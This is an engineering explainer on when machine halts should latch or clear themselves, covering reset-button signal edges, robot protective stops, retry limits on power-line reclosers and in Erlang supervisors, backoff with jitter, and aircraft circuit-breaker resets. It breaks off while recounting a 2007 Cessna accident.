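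The requirements have the machine check its own safeguards and the person check for what the safeguards cannot detect, mainly somebody still inside the danger zone. If the reset button is around a corner from that zone, the person cannot make this check from the button, even if the control works perfectly.

The new edition also requires designers to write down the restart rule early, so a programmer should never have to invent it while writing the code. According to DGUV, the specification of each safety function must now include the event that triggers it, the permitted response time and the conditions for a restart afterwards.

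### Why a taped button cannot reset the machine

A worker may tape down the reset button to avoid walking to it, and a worn button can jam in the pressed position. If the control checked only whether the button was down, a taped or jammed button would turn every latched halt into a self-clearing one. Closing the gate would immediately cancel the stop command, without anyone looking into the danger zone.

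The reset control responds to a change in the button's signal, which is on while the button is down and off while it is up. Engineers call the change from off to on a *rising edge* and the change from on to off a *falling edge*. A button taped down keeps the signal on and produces neither edge, so the halt stays latched.

According to PLCnext, the previous edition specified a falling edge, so the reset took effect when the person released the button. A button that jams while pressed therefore doesn't trigger a reset, because it never comes back up. Many manuals still require a falling edge, but that rule is out of date. The 2023 edition requires a *monitored signal change*, and DGUV explains that either edge can trigger the reset.

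The monitoring matters because an edge can occur without anyone touching the button. If the wire from a taped button breaks, the signal drops from on to off, as if someone had let go. If the power fails and returns while the button is taped, the signal may appear to rise from off to on as the controller starts up. A control that accepted any edge would reset in one or the other of these cases. A sensible design also checks that the signal was off before the press and that the press lasted a plausible time, perhaps between 0.2 and 3 seconds.

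ABB's controller resets on the rising edge of the reset signal, when the signal changes from off to on. If the signal is already on while the controller is waiting for somebody to release the emergency stop, the controller reports an error and keeps the safety output off. It cannot leave the error state until the signal goes off, so holding down the reset button in advance does not work.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

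An industrial robot has an *emergency stop*, which a person triggers by pressing a button, and a *protective stop*, which a safeguard such as a gate switch or laser scanner normally triggers. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging industrial data, notes that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required every robot to have at least one protective stop that such devices could be connected to.

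| | Emergency stop | Protective stop |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | A person presses a button | A safeguard detects a person or an open gate |
| Stop category | 0 or 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Reset | Always manual | Manual or automatic |
| Default performance level, 2025 edition | c | d |

*Safety-rated Stop Function*, a manual page from Doosan Robotics, follows this pattern. It lists safe torque off or safe stop 1 for the emergency stop, and any of the three functions for the protective stop.

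An emergency stop has to latch because the person who pressed the button may have seen a danger that the robot's sensors may not detect, such as a trapped colleague, a loose workpiece or smoke. Under the Machinery Regulation, the button must stay engaged until somebody deliberately disengages it, and disengaging it must only permit a restart, not cause one. IEC 60204-1, as ABB quotes it, likewise requires that a reset "shall not restart the machinery but only permit restarting". Whoever resets the stop must also release the same button that triggered it, which brings them to the place where somebody noticed the danger.

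A protective stop has a narrower and better-known cause. When a scanner stops a robot because someone has entered its field, the scanner can often detect that the person has left. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 therefore allowed either a manual or an automatic reset.

ISO published a thoroughly revised edition in February 2025. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from IBF, a firm that sells safety-engineering software, lists the restart interlock and the reset among the provisions that changed. Designers should therefore take the conditions for an automatic reset from the 2025 text rather than from a manual written for the previous edition.

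The performance levels in the table run from a to e, according to how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation on average, and level c less than three. The emergency stop has the lower default because it is a backup for when other measures fail, while the protective stop has to work every time somebody walks into the scanner's field. The Machinery Regulation expressly forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for those other measures.

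The 2025 edition also requires a safety function for normal stops, such as at the end of a shift. IBF explains that this should discourage people from using the emergency stop for routine stops. This also helps with resets, because somebody who releases the emergency stop every morning will come to see this as part of switching the robot on and may not check why it was pressed.

### Can a person stand inside undetected?

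A protective stop, such as one triggered by a light curtain on a press, may reset automatically only if nobody can be in the danger zone undetected. The same curtain can meet this condition on one machine but not on another, partly because a machine that takes longer to stop needs more space behind the curtain, and a person may be able to stand in that space undetected.

#### A small light curtain

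Take a press with an opening 40 centimetres wide and 30 high, behind a light curtain. The press and its control together need 0.1 seconds to stop the tool. Designers commonly assume that a hand approaches at 2 metres per second, so it could travel

2 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.2 m

before the tool stops. If the curtain's beams are close enough together to detect a finger, the designer can place it about 20 centimetres from the tool. The press bed fills the space below the opening, so nobody can stand between the curtain and the tool. Clear beams therefore mean that the zone is empty, so the protective stop may reset automatically, although the next stroke may still need its own start command.

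Now suppose that an older press with a wide, floor-level opening needs 0.4 seconds to stop. For distances beyond half a metre, designers usually assume an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second, which gives

1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m.

The slower press has the same curtain, but the curtain has to stand 64 centimetres from the tool. An adult can stand in that gap undetected, so this press needs a manual reset. The designer could also close the gap with a fixed obstacle or add a second sensor that covers it.

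#### A walk-in robot cell

When a technician enters a robot's fenced cell to free a jammed part, the gate switch triggers a protective stop. If a passing colleague then closes the gate, an automatic reset would end the stop while the technician is still next to the robot, because the gate is shut and every safeguard is working.

The stop must latch until somebody resets it from outside the fence. The reset button must be out of reach from inside the cell, or a technician could press it through the mesh. The person at the button must also be able to see the whole cell. If a conveyor hides one corner, they might reset the stop without knowing that a colleague is kneeling behind it.

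A second button solves this problem. The person walks to the hidden corner, checks that it is empty, presses a button there, leaves, closes the gate and presses the outer button. The control accepts the reset only if the presses come in this order and within a set time. If the walk takes 12 seconds, a limit of 20 seconds leaves some margin. A limit of five minutes would give someone else time to enter after the check.

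ISO's draft standard on whole-body access, *Safety of machinery* (2025), covers this kind of time-limited sequence. Its other measures include making openings too small to enter, isolating the energy supply, putting obstacles where people might stand, and detecting people's presence.

An automatic reset may be acceptable if a scanner covers the entire floor of the cell, because it keeps detecting the technician after the gate has closed. But the scanner covers a flat plane, often a few tens of centimetres above the floor, and may miss a person who has climbed onto a pallet or the robot's base. Before relying on the scanner, the designer has to find and check every place where a person could stand, sit or climb.

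Remote access creates the same problem. An engineer in another city may see from the controller that the gate is closed, but cannot tell from that whether anyone is inside. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to limit remote access by default, so that it cannot endanger anyone unnoticed in the hazard zone.

### Robots that stop and continue around people

Collaborative robots share their workspace with people, often without a fence. If such a robot needed a manual reset every time somebody came near, it might be halted for most of the shift. These robots therefore often use a self-clearing halt, stopping when a person approaches and resuming when the person leaves.

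IBF lists three types of collaboration in the 2025 edition. In hand-guided control, a person steers the robot by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps a minimum distance from people by slowing down or stopping. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only within limits on pressure and force.

For speed and separation monitoring, the required distance has to cover everything that can happen before the robot stands still. In simplified form it is

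*S* = *v*(*r* + *s*) + *ur* + *b* + *m*,

where *v* is the person's speed, *r* the time the system takes to react, *s* the time the robot takes to brake, *u* the robot's speed towards the person, *b* its braking distance and *m* a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot, moving at 1 metre per second, brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.20 metres, the minimum distance is 1.09 metres.

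Before restarting, the robot should wait until the person is beyond the distance required for the speed at which it will resume, or else resume more slowly. When the robot is at a standstill, the terms for its speed and braking drop out of the formula, which then gives only 0.36 metres. A program that used this distance would let the robot start with somebody half a metre away, and then stop it again as soon as it picked up speed.

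Two kinds of monitoring have to stay active during the halt:

- The sensors must keep detecting people throughout the shared space. It is not enough to detect that somebody has crossed the boundary on the way out, because two people may have entered and only one left.
- If the motors still have power, the control must keep checking that the robot is not moving. ISO's *Robotics*, the second part of the 2025 edition, covers this function as *monitored standstill*.

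The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 allowed a robot to resume automatically once a person had left the shared space, but required a category 0 stop if the standstill function failed. That stop should latch even if the fault then disappears, because the fault is in equipment that protects people. A stop caused by a scanner failure should latch for the same reason. A scanner that detects a person is working normally, so the robot can stop for people hundreds of times a day without anybody inspecting it.

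Power and force limiting needs more caution. IBF distinguishes between contact that pushes a person away and contact that clamps part of the body so the person cannot escape. A robot that measures only joint forces may detect a clamped hand while pushing against it, but after stopping, the robot may have no reliable sign that the hand is gone. Unless another sensor can confirm that the person is free, a halt after clamping should last until someone releases it.

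### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe. Until then the directive applies, and its rule on restarting is essentially the same.

Under that rule, a machine may start, or restart after a stoppage "whatever the cause", only when somebody deliberately operates a control. But a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation thus permits self-clearing halts, but the manufacturer must show that they are safe.

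The regulation also contains a version of the undetected-person test. From each control position, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal before it starts and give people time to leave or prevent the start. The warning is the weakest of these protections because it depends on the person in the zone hearing it and being able to move.

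The return of power or a network connection after a failure must not start the machine unexpectedly either. This matters for halts that look like simple availability faults, because people often enter a machine while it has no power.

#### Supervising autonomous mobile machinery

The regulation adds rules for *autonomous mobile machinery*, meaning mobile machines that carry out their essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. It does not cover cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval law, but it could cover a driverless loader in a quarry.

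Where relevant, such a machine must have a *supervisory function*, through which a person receives information and alerts remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive. The function may let the supervisor only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state, and only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.

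Suppose the loader halts because mud has covered the scanner that detects people. The regulation does not allow the supervisor to restart it remotely, even with a clear camera view, because a protective device is not working. Somebody has to go and clean the scanner. If the loader had halted because a truck blocked its route, and the truck had since left, the supervisor could check the area on camera and restart it remotely.

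Read literally, the conditions on the supervisor's orders also apply to the order to stop, so the supervisor could not give it when a protective device had failed. The machine should stop by itself in that case, since the regulation requires its control system to perform the safety functions even when a supervisor is giving orders.

#### Standards and machine learning

The revised robot standards do not yet settle how manufacturers can comply with the new regulation. The EU cited them in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so a robot that meets them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, but IBF notes that this presumption is under the old directive. A manufacturer who plans to sell robots after January 2027 therefore has to check whether the EU has also cited the standards under the regulation. European standards bodies must withdraw conflicting national standards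 by March 2027, according to the foreword of the first part of the revised standards, ISO's *Robotics* (2025).

The rules have a larger gap where a machine-learning system detects people. If a camera system decides that a cell is empty and lets the robot restart, safety depends on the system's ability to recognise a person who is crouching, partly hidden or dressed in the same grey as the floor. DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. EUROGIP adds that harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, and that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation.

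The regulation already requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. It also prohibits the machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while learning, if this could lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that loses production time whenever people walk past may therefore learn to take a different route, but it may not learn to shorten the minimum distance for restarting.

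## Automatic resumption: checks, waiting times and retry limits

When a halt clears itself, the system's own checks take the place of a person's inspection. Take a pump that draws water from a tank to irrigate fields. It halts when the water is less than 50 centimetres deep, because running dry would ruin its seals. Once the tank starts to refill, the controller should go through six steps:

1. The trigger has gone, so the level sensor reads more than 50 centimetres. A controller that skipped this step and simply restarted after ten minutes could run the pump dry.
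2. The trigger has stayed away for a set time, such as five minutes. Wind can raise waves that lift the reading above the limit for a few seconds, and without the wait the pump would start and stop with the waves.
3. An independent signal agrees, such as a float switch elsewhere in the tank. Without it, a level sensor stuck at 90 centimetres would restart the pump in an empty tank.
4. The controller refreshes its stored state. Before the halt, it may have been watering the north field until noon. If it is now two o'clock and the farmer has opened the valves to the south field, the old schedule would water the wrong crop.
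5. The pump resumes at reduced speed and returns to full speed after ten minutes of steady flow. If the earlier steps missed something, such as weeds across the inlet, a pump at full speed could be damaged before the controller detected the problem.
6. The controller records the halt, the readings that ended it and the restart. Without a record, nobody may notice that the pump now halts every night, which could be the first sign of a leaking tank.

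Waiting does not help much if running the pump brings back the condition that halted it. At 51 centimetres the pump would pass every check, draw the level below 50 within minutes and halt again. The designer can prevent this by setting a higher level for restarting, perhaps 80 centimetres. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, describes a method that also uses separate thresholds for stopping and resuming. The robot asks a person to take over when its estimated risk of failing the task rises above one threshold. It takes back control only when the risk has fallen below a second threshold and its proposed action agrees with the person's.

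The independent signal also has to be independent in practice. A float switch that shares a cable or power supply with the level sensor can fail when the sensor does. Gao and colleagues warn that in robots, a shared fault in power, memory or scheduling can disable both the control program and its safeguards.

The record is the easiest step to leave out, because the pump runs just as well without it, but a record can reveal a developing fault. *Discovering and Diagnosing Protection Anomalies on Distribution Systems* (Wischkaemper, Benner and colleagues, 2023) describes 79 short surges of current that sensitive recorders on power lines picked up over six and a half months, all traced to one failing cable fitting. Each surge ended by itself and could have passed for a harmless disturbance, but the series showed that a part was wearing out.

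### Regaining safety, regaining the task and resuming it

A system that has returned to a safe state may still be unable to continue its task. Gao and colleagues separate three outcomes, each of which can occur without the next: *safe-state recovery* removes the immediate hazard, *task recovery* restores the conditions for reaching the goal, and *task resumption* continues the work.

Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a mug to the sink when somebody reaches across its path. The robot stops and sets the mug down on the counter to make the situation safe. When the person steps back, the robot has to find the mug, which the person may have moved, and grip it again before it can resume. If the person has washed the mug in the meantime, the robot has no task to resume.

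*RoboRecover* (2026), a test of how well robots continue after something has gone wrong, covers this last case in its definition of a recoverable state. A disturbed state counts as recoverable only if the original instruction and success criterion are still valid and some control program could still complete the task. A restart rule should include a similar check, because a system can pass every test of its own condition and then carry out an order that nobody wants any more.

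*CarryOn* (2026) is a control system for robots that assist people. If the robot's next movement would bring its gripper too close to an obstacle, the robot backs away and checks again. After an interruption, a recovery routine tries to restore the physical conditions for the task, for example by gripping a dropped object. If the routine succeeds, the task can continue, but a separate component judges whether the task is complete. The routine also requests resumption if its fallback motion fails. A safety halt could not follow that rule, because after a failed motion the robot may not be where its next movement should start.

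Recovering from a fault can make stored state out of date. In *Taking Recoveries to Task* (2020), a robot in the FetchIt! competition had to recognise objects and pick them up. After any fault, it restarted the whole task, including the recognition, because its recovery movements could have changed the scene. Resuming from the exact point of interruption would have been faster, but the robot could have reached for an object it had just knocked aside.

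Designers also need to test recovery together with the normal control program. Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, simulated a car whose driving program sometimes got stuck. When they added a routine that reversed the car out of trouble, the program's overall score got worse on all three road layouts. The program had never learned what to do after such an intervention. Results improved when they trained a program to work with the routine. This was a simulation with 20 runs per condition, but it shows that a sound recovery routine can still return control to a program that hasn't learned how to continue.

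### The power-line recloser

The electricity industry has decades of experience with self-clearing halts. A *recloser* is a circuit breaker on an overhead line that opens when it detects a fault and then closes again automatically. Many faults, such as a lightning strike or a branch brushing the wires, pass quickly, but the electric arc they start can continue because hot, ionised air conducts current. Switching off the power briefly lets the air cool and the arc go out.

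The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *Electricity-caused fire*, part of an Australian inquiry into the fires of February 2009, describes the sequence. The recloser opens, waits for a set *dead time* with no current flowing, and closes. If the fault has gone, the recloser stays closed and customers notice only a flicker. If the fault is still there, the recloser opens again and the cycle repeats. Utilities commonly allow up to three recloses, so the first few halts can clear themselves. If the fault remains after the last reclose, the recloser *locks out*. This halt is latched, and the power stays off until somebody restores it.

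Later attempts can differ from the first. Many reclosers open quickly the first two times and more slowly the next two. The quick openings give a temporary fault a chance to clear before any fuse melts. The slow ones let the fault current flow long enough to melt a fuse on the faulty side branch, so that the next reclose can restore power to the rest of the line. GE's *Introduction To Autoreclose*, from a protective relay manual, adds that repeated recloses may burn away the cause of a semi-permanent fault, such as a twig lying across two wires.

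A recloser skips two of the six steps that the pump went through. Its usual sensors detect a fault by the current the fault draws, so they cannot show whether the fault has gone while the line is dead, and no second signal confirms that it has. The recloser tests the line by switching the power back on, so each attempt is both the check and the restart, and a failed check sends current into the fault again.

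Utilities accept this because most faults are transient. According to the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission, about 70 to 75% of faults over a year are. Without reclosers, each of these faults could leave customers without power for one to three hours while a crew replaced a fuse and patrolled the line. Wischkaemper and colleagues cite studies in which as many as 90% of faults cleared within three recloses, but warn that even the most recent of these studies are decades old and their findings may no longer hold. A utility should therefore use its own fault records where it can.

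#### What a failed attempt costs

Reclosing into a fault can damage equipment far from the fault. The surge of current exposes the windings of upstream transformers to mechanical damage (Atienza and Kelley, 2018, *Evaluating Overhead Line Reclosing Sequences Based on Transformer Through-Fault Exposure*). EPRI's *Distribution Protection Options to Reduce Damage/Improve Safety* (2020) describes some newer devices that reduce this risk by limiting the energy that goes into a fault during a reclose attempt. With these devices, the system resumes at reduced scope even while it tests whether the fault has cleared.

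A reclose can also kill. The Electrical Safety Authority's *Reclosure Jurisdictional Review* (2022), a Canadian survey of practice, summarises a case from a test site in Nevada in which a drilling machine's mast touched overhead wires. The breaker cut the power immediately, but it was set to reclose at once, again after 15 seconds and again after a further 30. A worker who touched the machine was electrocuted. The appeal court noted that he may have been partly justified in touching it if he believed that the first contact had cut the power.

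Under the sorting questions for self-clearing faults, a recloser should latch the first time it opens, because it cannot detect a person in contact with the line. Utilities reclose anyway, and American courts have often accepted this. In a 1962 case, the court noted that breakers in a system the size of the Tennessee Valley Authority's operated about 1,000 times a week, and that a utility required to investigate each interruption would spend all its time patrolling lines. This is a reasonable argument against investigating every interruption, since long outages also endanger people, but reclosing still puts anyone touching the line at risk.

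Power may return after a lockout without anyone inspecting the line. In an Electrical Safety Authority survey of 11 Canadian utilities, three normally tried again about a minute after the automatic attempts had failed, and seven said their practice varied. Eight inspected the line or its fault indicators before restoring service. For the others, the lockout may only change who sends the next command to close.

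### Why retries need a limit

Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the fault is persistent. Suppose that 80% of faults are transient, a round figure between the two estimates above, and that each attempt clears a transient fault with probability 0.75. Out of 1,000 faults, 800 are transient and 200 are persistent. The first attempt clears 600 of the transient faults, which leaves 200 of each kind, so a fault that survives one attempt is equally likely to be transient or persistent.

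| Failed attempts so far | Transient faults left | Persistent faults left | Chance that the fault is persistent | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 80% | 15% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 200 | 94% | 4% |

In general, if *q* is the share of persistent faults and *c* the chance that an attempt clears a transient one, the chance that a fault is persistent after *n* failed attempts is

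*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ].

Three attempts restore power after about 788 of the 1,000 faults. A fourth would restore about nine more, but would send current into about 203 lines that still had a fault. Each failed attempt raises *p* in the earlier comparison between *p* × *H* and *W*, so another restart may not be worth trying even if the first one was.

The calculation makes three assumptions:

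- Retrying never clears a persistent fault.
- Each attempt has the same chance of clearing a transient fault, however many have failed before.
- The attempts do not change the fault.

The second assumption is doubtful, because the easy faults clear first. If the 200 transient faults left after the first attempt have only a 25% chance of clearing at the second, the second attempt clears 50 faults instead of 150. A fault that remains is then persistent with a probability of 57%, not 80%, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the fault is persistent than the table shows. But the second attempt also works only 12.5% of the time, so there is still a case for stopping early.

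The third assumption can fail because an attempt may clear the fault or make it worse. It may burn away a twig, or melt a wire that the first surge had only weakened.

#### When the limit itself fails

A retry limit fails if the mechanism that enforces it fails. Wischkaemper and colleagues documented 12 cases in which a recloser that should have locked out after a few operations kept opening and closing, dozens or even hundreds of times. One operated about 320 times in 22 minutes. Another operated 1,100 times, then 73 more times in a second episode three months later. In most cases the utility did not know. The researchers suspect that the lockout mechanism failed in older, hydraulic reclosers, which generally cannot report their operations.

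The recorders that detected these cases were at the substation, separate from the reclosers. A similarly independent counter could also trip a second breaker when a recloser exceeds its retry limit. The limit is part of the protective equipment, so a recloser that has exceeded it has an integrity fault and should stay out of service until someone inspects it.

### Reclosing in high fire danger

On a hot, dry, windy day, a failed reclosing attempt can start a fire, and more of the faults are persistent because the wind brings down trees and breaks wires. On 7 February 2009, the day of the worst of the Victorian fires, only 85 of the 264 outages (32%) on one company's three-phase lines with reclosers were transient, compared with the usual 70% or more.

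With that share and the same 0.75 chance of clearing a transient fault, the first attempt would work only 24% of the time. After one failure, there would be an 89% chance that the fault was persistent. Results on other high-danger days were less extreme. The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission also reports five years of data from a second company. On ordinary days, 70% of its breaker operations ended in a successful reclose, compared with 53% on days when the authorities banned all open-air fires.

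Automatic reclosing normally limits power outages, but it prolonged the arcing in the deadly Kilmore East fire. After the initial fault, a recloser restored power to a fallen line three times, so the line arced in four bursts totalling 3.6 seconds. With reclosing disabled, it would have arced for 0.2 seconds. The total was 18 times as long, rather than four times, presumably because the later attempts used the slow setting that gives fuses time to melt. According to expert evidence to the inquiry, the fire probably would not have started if the utility had disabled reclosing.

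The inquiry recommended different limits for different equipment. The text of its Recommendation 32, in a database of the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre, tells utilities to

- disable reclosing on single-wire rural lines for the six riskiest weeks of every fire season, and
- allow only one reclose before lockout on the larger 22-kilovolt lines on days of total fire ban.

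The period was six weeks because the rural lines had more than 1,000 oil-filled reclosers with no remote control, and a worker had to visit each one to change its setting. Nobody could do that for a single day's weather. The state has since replaced much of this equipment. The Victorian Government's *Powerline Bushfire Safety Program* reports more than 1,700 new reclosers on such lines, and the World Energy Council's *Victorian Bushfires* (2019) states that the new devices cut off power after a single operation on the most dangerous days. If a retry limit has to change with conditions, operators need equipment they can adjust in time.

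Utilities in North America use similar settings, which open the recloser without deliberate delay and block it from closing again. According to PG&E's *Wildfire Safety Outages*, the Californian company's settings cut the power within a tenth of a second, and crews then patrol the line. BenitoLink's *PG&E's new wildfire plan* reports the company's estimate that these settings reduced reportable ignitions in 2024 by 72% from the 2018 to 2020 average. Some of that reduction may be due to the company's other work, which included burying lines, trimming trees and inspecting equipment, or to differences in weather between years.

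They also cause unnecessary holds. Three of the 79 surges from the failing cable fitting occurred while such settings were active. Each surge ended by itself before the recloser had time to open, but the recloser opened anyway and cut off 1,900 customers. Crews then had to patrol the line, where there was nothing to find. Wischkaemper and colleagues call such a patrol a worst case, because the utility must either repeat it or restore power without knowing the cause.

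### Restart limits in software

Restarting a program takes a fraction of a second, so software can go through many failed restarts before anybody notices. Erlang, a programming language Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, has a built-in limit on restarts. A program called a *supervisor* starts other programs, watches them and restarts any that stop. Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* describes two settings: the *intensity*, which is the number of restarts allowed, and the *period* over which the supervisor counts them. By default, the supervisor allows one restart in five seconds.

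If the restarts exceed the limit, the supervisor shuts down all its programs and then itself. The supervisor one level up then either restarts the whole group or shuts down too. If the shutdowns reach the top level, the application ends. Restarting a larger group can help when the fault is in something several programs share, such as a corrupted table in memory, because it rebuilds more of the stored state. However, programs that a supervisor added while it was running do not come back when it restarts, so the application may resume with parts missing.

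Restart limits multiply across levels of supervisors. If the top supervisor allows 10 restarts and the one below it also allows 10, a program that keeps crashing restarts about 100 times before the application stops. The guide suggests allowing at most three restarts at the top level.

#### Counters that reset too soon

A limit on restarts per period stops a fault only if the fault recurs quickly enough. If a supervisor allows 10 restarts per second, a program that crashes five times a second never reaches the limit and restarts forever. A limit of five restarts per 30 seconds allows a burst of five, which is enough for many programs to recover, but averages no more than one restart every six seconds over the long run. If the period is too long, the supervisor counts unrelated faults together. With five restarts allowed per hour, a burst of five followed by a single crash 50 minutes later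 would shut the group down.

Hardware has the same problem. The *Installation and Operation Manual* for a high-voltage radio-frequency unit describes a controller that restarts by itself after most faults, but latches if three occur within 20 seconds. An interlock stuck open triggers the fault again as soon as the unit recovers, so the unit soon latches. But suppose a part overheats after 12 seconds of operation and cools at once when the unit stops. At most two faults then occur within any 20 seconds, so the unit could halt and restart about 7,200 times a day without latching.

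Some designs use a simpler counter, which returns to zero after every successful restart. If a restart counts as successful once the program has run for a minute, but the program slowly fills its memory and crashes after an hour, the count never rises above one. The counter should reset only after the system has run for longer than a recurring fault would take to return. If nobody knows how long that is, it helps to add a second limit over a longer period, such as ten restarts in a day on top of three in 20 seconds. The count must also be stored where a reboot won't erase it, or every attempt counts as the first.

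The period also depends on who is available to respond. For systems without live monitoring, such as a controller inside a machine, Erlang's guide suggests a limit of about one restart a minute before the fault passes to the next level up. A system that has to keep trying might allow one or two restarts a second. The faster limit suits faults where retrying does no harm. If each retry heats a motor or sends a duplicate payment, the system should latch long before it has retried once a second for an hour.

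### Growing and randomised delays

The length of a transient fault is rarely known in advance, so no single waiting time suits every case. Frequent retries waste attempts while a long fault persists, but a long wait can keep the system halted well after a short fault has cleared. The usual compromise is to start with a short wait and lengthen it after each failure. The breaker at the Nevada test site, for example, closed at once, then after 15 seconds, then after another 30.

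Software often doubles the wait after each attempt, which engineers call *exponential backoff*. With a first wait of one second, the attempts come 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds after the halt, ignoring the time each attempt takes. Designers usually set a maximum wait, because otherwise the waits would soon grow to hours. With a maximum of one minute, a system would make about 64 attempts in the first hour, compared with 3,600 if it tried every second. Longer waits can delay the restart, however. If the fault clears 32 seconds after the halt, just after the fifth attempt, the system stays stopped for another 31 seconds. Until the waits reach the maximum, this delay is never much longer than the fault lasted.

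Growing delays can make a limit on restarts per period ineffective. For example, a supervisor may be set to give up after more than five restarts in 30 seconds. If the waits between restarts start at two seconds and double each time, the first six restarts span 62 seconds and later ones are further apart, so the supervisor never reaches its limit. A system with growing delays therefore needs a limit on the total number of attempts or the total time spent trying.

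Doubling the waits does not help when many units stop at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 irrigation controllers lose their connection to a central server when it restarts, and the server can accept 50 connections a second. If every controller retries after exactly one second, the server accepts 50 and rejects the other 950, which all retry together two seconds later. In a worse case, the surge crashes the server, and the controllers' repeated attempts to reconnect keep it down.

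If each controller instead waits for a random time of up to 40 seconds, about 25 requests arrive per second, which is half of what the server can handle. Engineers call this random part of the wait *jitter*. The range needed depends on the number of units and the capacity of the resource they share. With a range of 10 seconds, 100 requests would arrive per second, twice the server's capacity. With a range of 20 seconds, the average arrival rate would equal the server's capacity, but random arrivals bunch together, so some requests would still fail.

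Electric motors have a similar problem when power returns after an outage, because a motor can draw several times its normal current as it starts. Twenty pumps that start together may trip the supply again. If one controller runs all the pumps on a site, it can start them ten seconds apart, which is more predictable than using random delays. Random delays are useful where the units cannot coordinate, for example when they belong to different owners.

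The random part must not shorten a wait that safety requires. If a gas burner needs 30 seconds to clear unburned gas from its chamber, a random wait between 0 and 60 seconds would relight it too soon about half the time. The controller should wait the full 30 seconds and then add the random part.

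## Resetting circuit breakers and flight computers in aircraft

Like a power-line recloser, an aircraft circuit breaker opens when too much current flows through the wiring it protects, but it does not close again by itself. The halt is latched until somebody pushes the breaker back in. For decades, though, pilots reset breakers almost as freely as a recloser closes, because the breakers were in the cockpit and custom allowed at least one reset.

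### The one-reset habit

In a typical breaker, current passes through a curved metal strip. Albright, in a guide for pilots, explains that too much current heats the strip until it snaps into the opposite curve and breaks the circuit. The strip has to cool before pushing the button can snap it back. Albright quotes an old US Air Force manual that put the cooling time at about three seconds, and mentions another manual that allowed three resets.

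Later, pilots usually reset a tripped breaker only once, after waiting one to three minutes. They reasoned that the breaker would stay in if a passing disturbance had tripped it, but would soon trip again if the circuit was faulty, in which case they would leave it out. The handbook of the Cessna 310R, a light aircraft with two piston engines, told pilots to wait about three minutes before pushing a breaker back in, and explained that a second trip indicated a short circuit.

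This amounts to a retry limit of one and, as with the recloser, the check consists of switching the power back on.

### Why one reset can do harm

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, objects that the habit of resetting tripped circuit breakers ignores how wiring fails. According to its report *In-flight Fire, Emergency Descent and Crash in a Residential Area* (2009), wiring damage accumulates, and cutting the power only pauses it.

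Suppose a wire has rubbed against a metal bracket until its insulation cracked. While the power is on, small arcs jump across the crack and char the insulation around it. The arcs stop when the breaker opens, but the charred patch remains. When the pilot pushes the breaker back in, the arcs resume and char more of the insulation.

Carbon conducts electricity, so the char can form a path that carries current across an insulating surface. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this *arc tracking*. A 1991 FAA circular on a type of insulation prone to arc tracking, quoted in *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 2000), warned that each attempt to restore power could make the effects progressively worse. A pilot who resets the breaker on a charred wire therefore starts from a worse position than before, unlike a recloser trying again after a lightning strike, when the air has recovered.

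Breakers also don't reliably detect wiring faults. The FAA's *Firefighting of General and High-Energy In-Flight Fires* (2023) warns that they act slowly and may not disconnect the circuit in time during arc tracking. Short bursts of arcing can char insulation without heating the breaker enough to trip it.

In a hypothetical set of 100 tripped breakers, 30 protect damaged wiring, and 18 of those trip again promptly after a reset. The other 12 stay in, along with the 70 that protect sound wiring. Of these 82 breakers, 12 (15%) therefore protect damaged wiring, and the pilot cannot tell which. The reset has also sent current through all 30 damaged circuits, including the 18 whose breakers tripped again. Pilots who routinely try one reset are assuming that a breaker protecting damaged wiring will always trip again, and that the current will do no harm before it does.

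Even when a breaker trips again immediately after a reset, the crew learns little about the fault. When a fire broke out on an Air Canada airliner in June 1983, three breakers for a rear lavatory tripped. According to Albright, the captain tried to reset all three, as policy then allowed, and remarked that one "pops as I push it". The repeated trip correctly indicated that a fault was still present, but not how serious it was. Twenty-three of the 46 people on board died. Investigators never identified the source of the fire, so nobody can say whether the resets contributed to it.

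### The accident at Sanford, Florida

On 9 July 2007, the weather radar went blank in flight on a Cessna 310R that belonged to NASCAR, the American stock-car racing association. The pilot switched the radar off and on, which didn't help, and then smelled burning electrical components. He turned the radar off and pulled its circuit breaker, and the smell went away. The aircraft flew for more than an hour afterward without trouble.

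The pilot imposed this halt himself because he could smell a fault that had not drawn enough current to trip the breaker.

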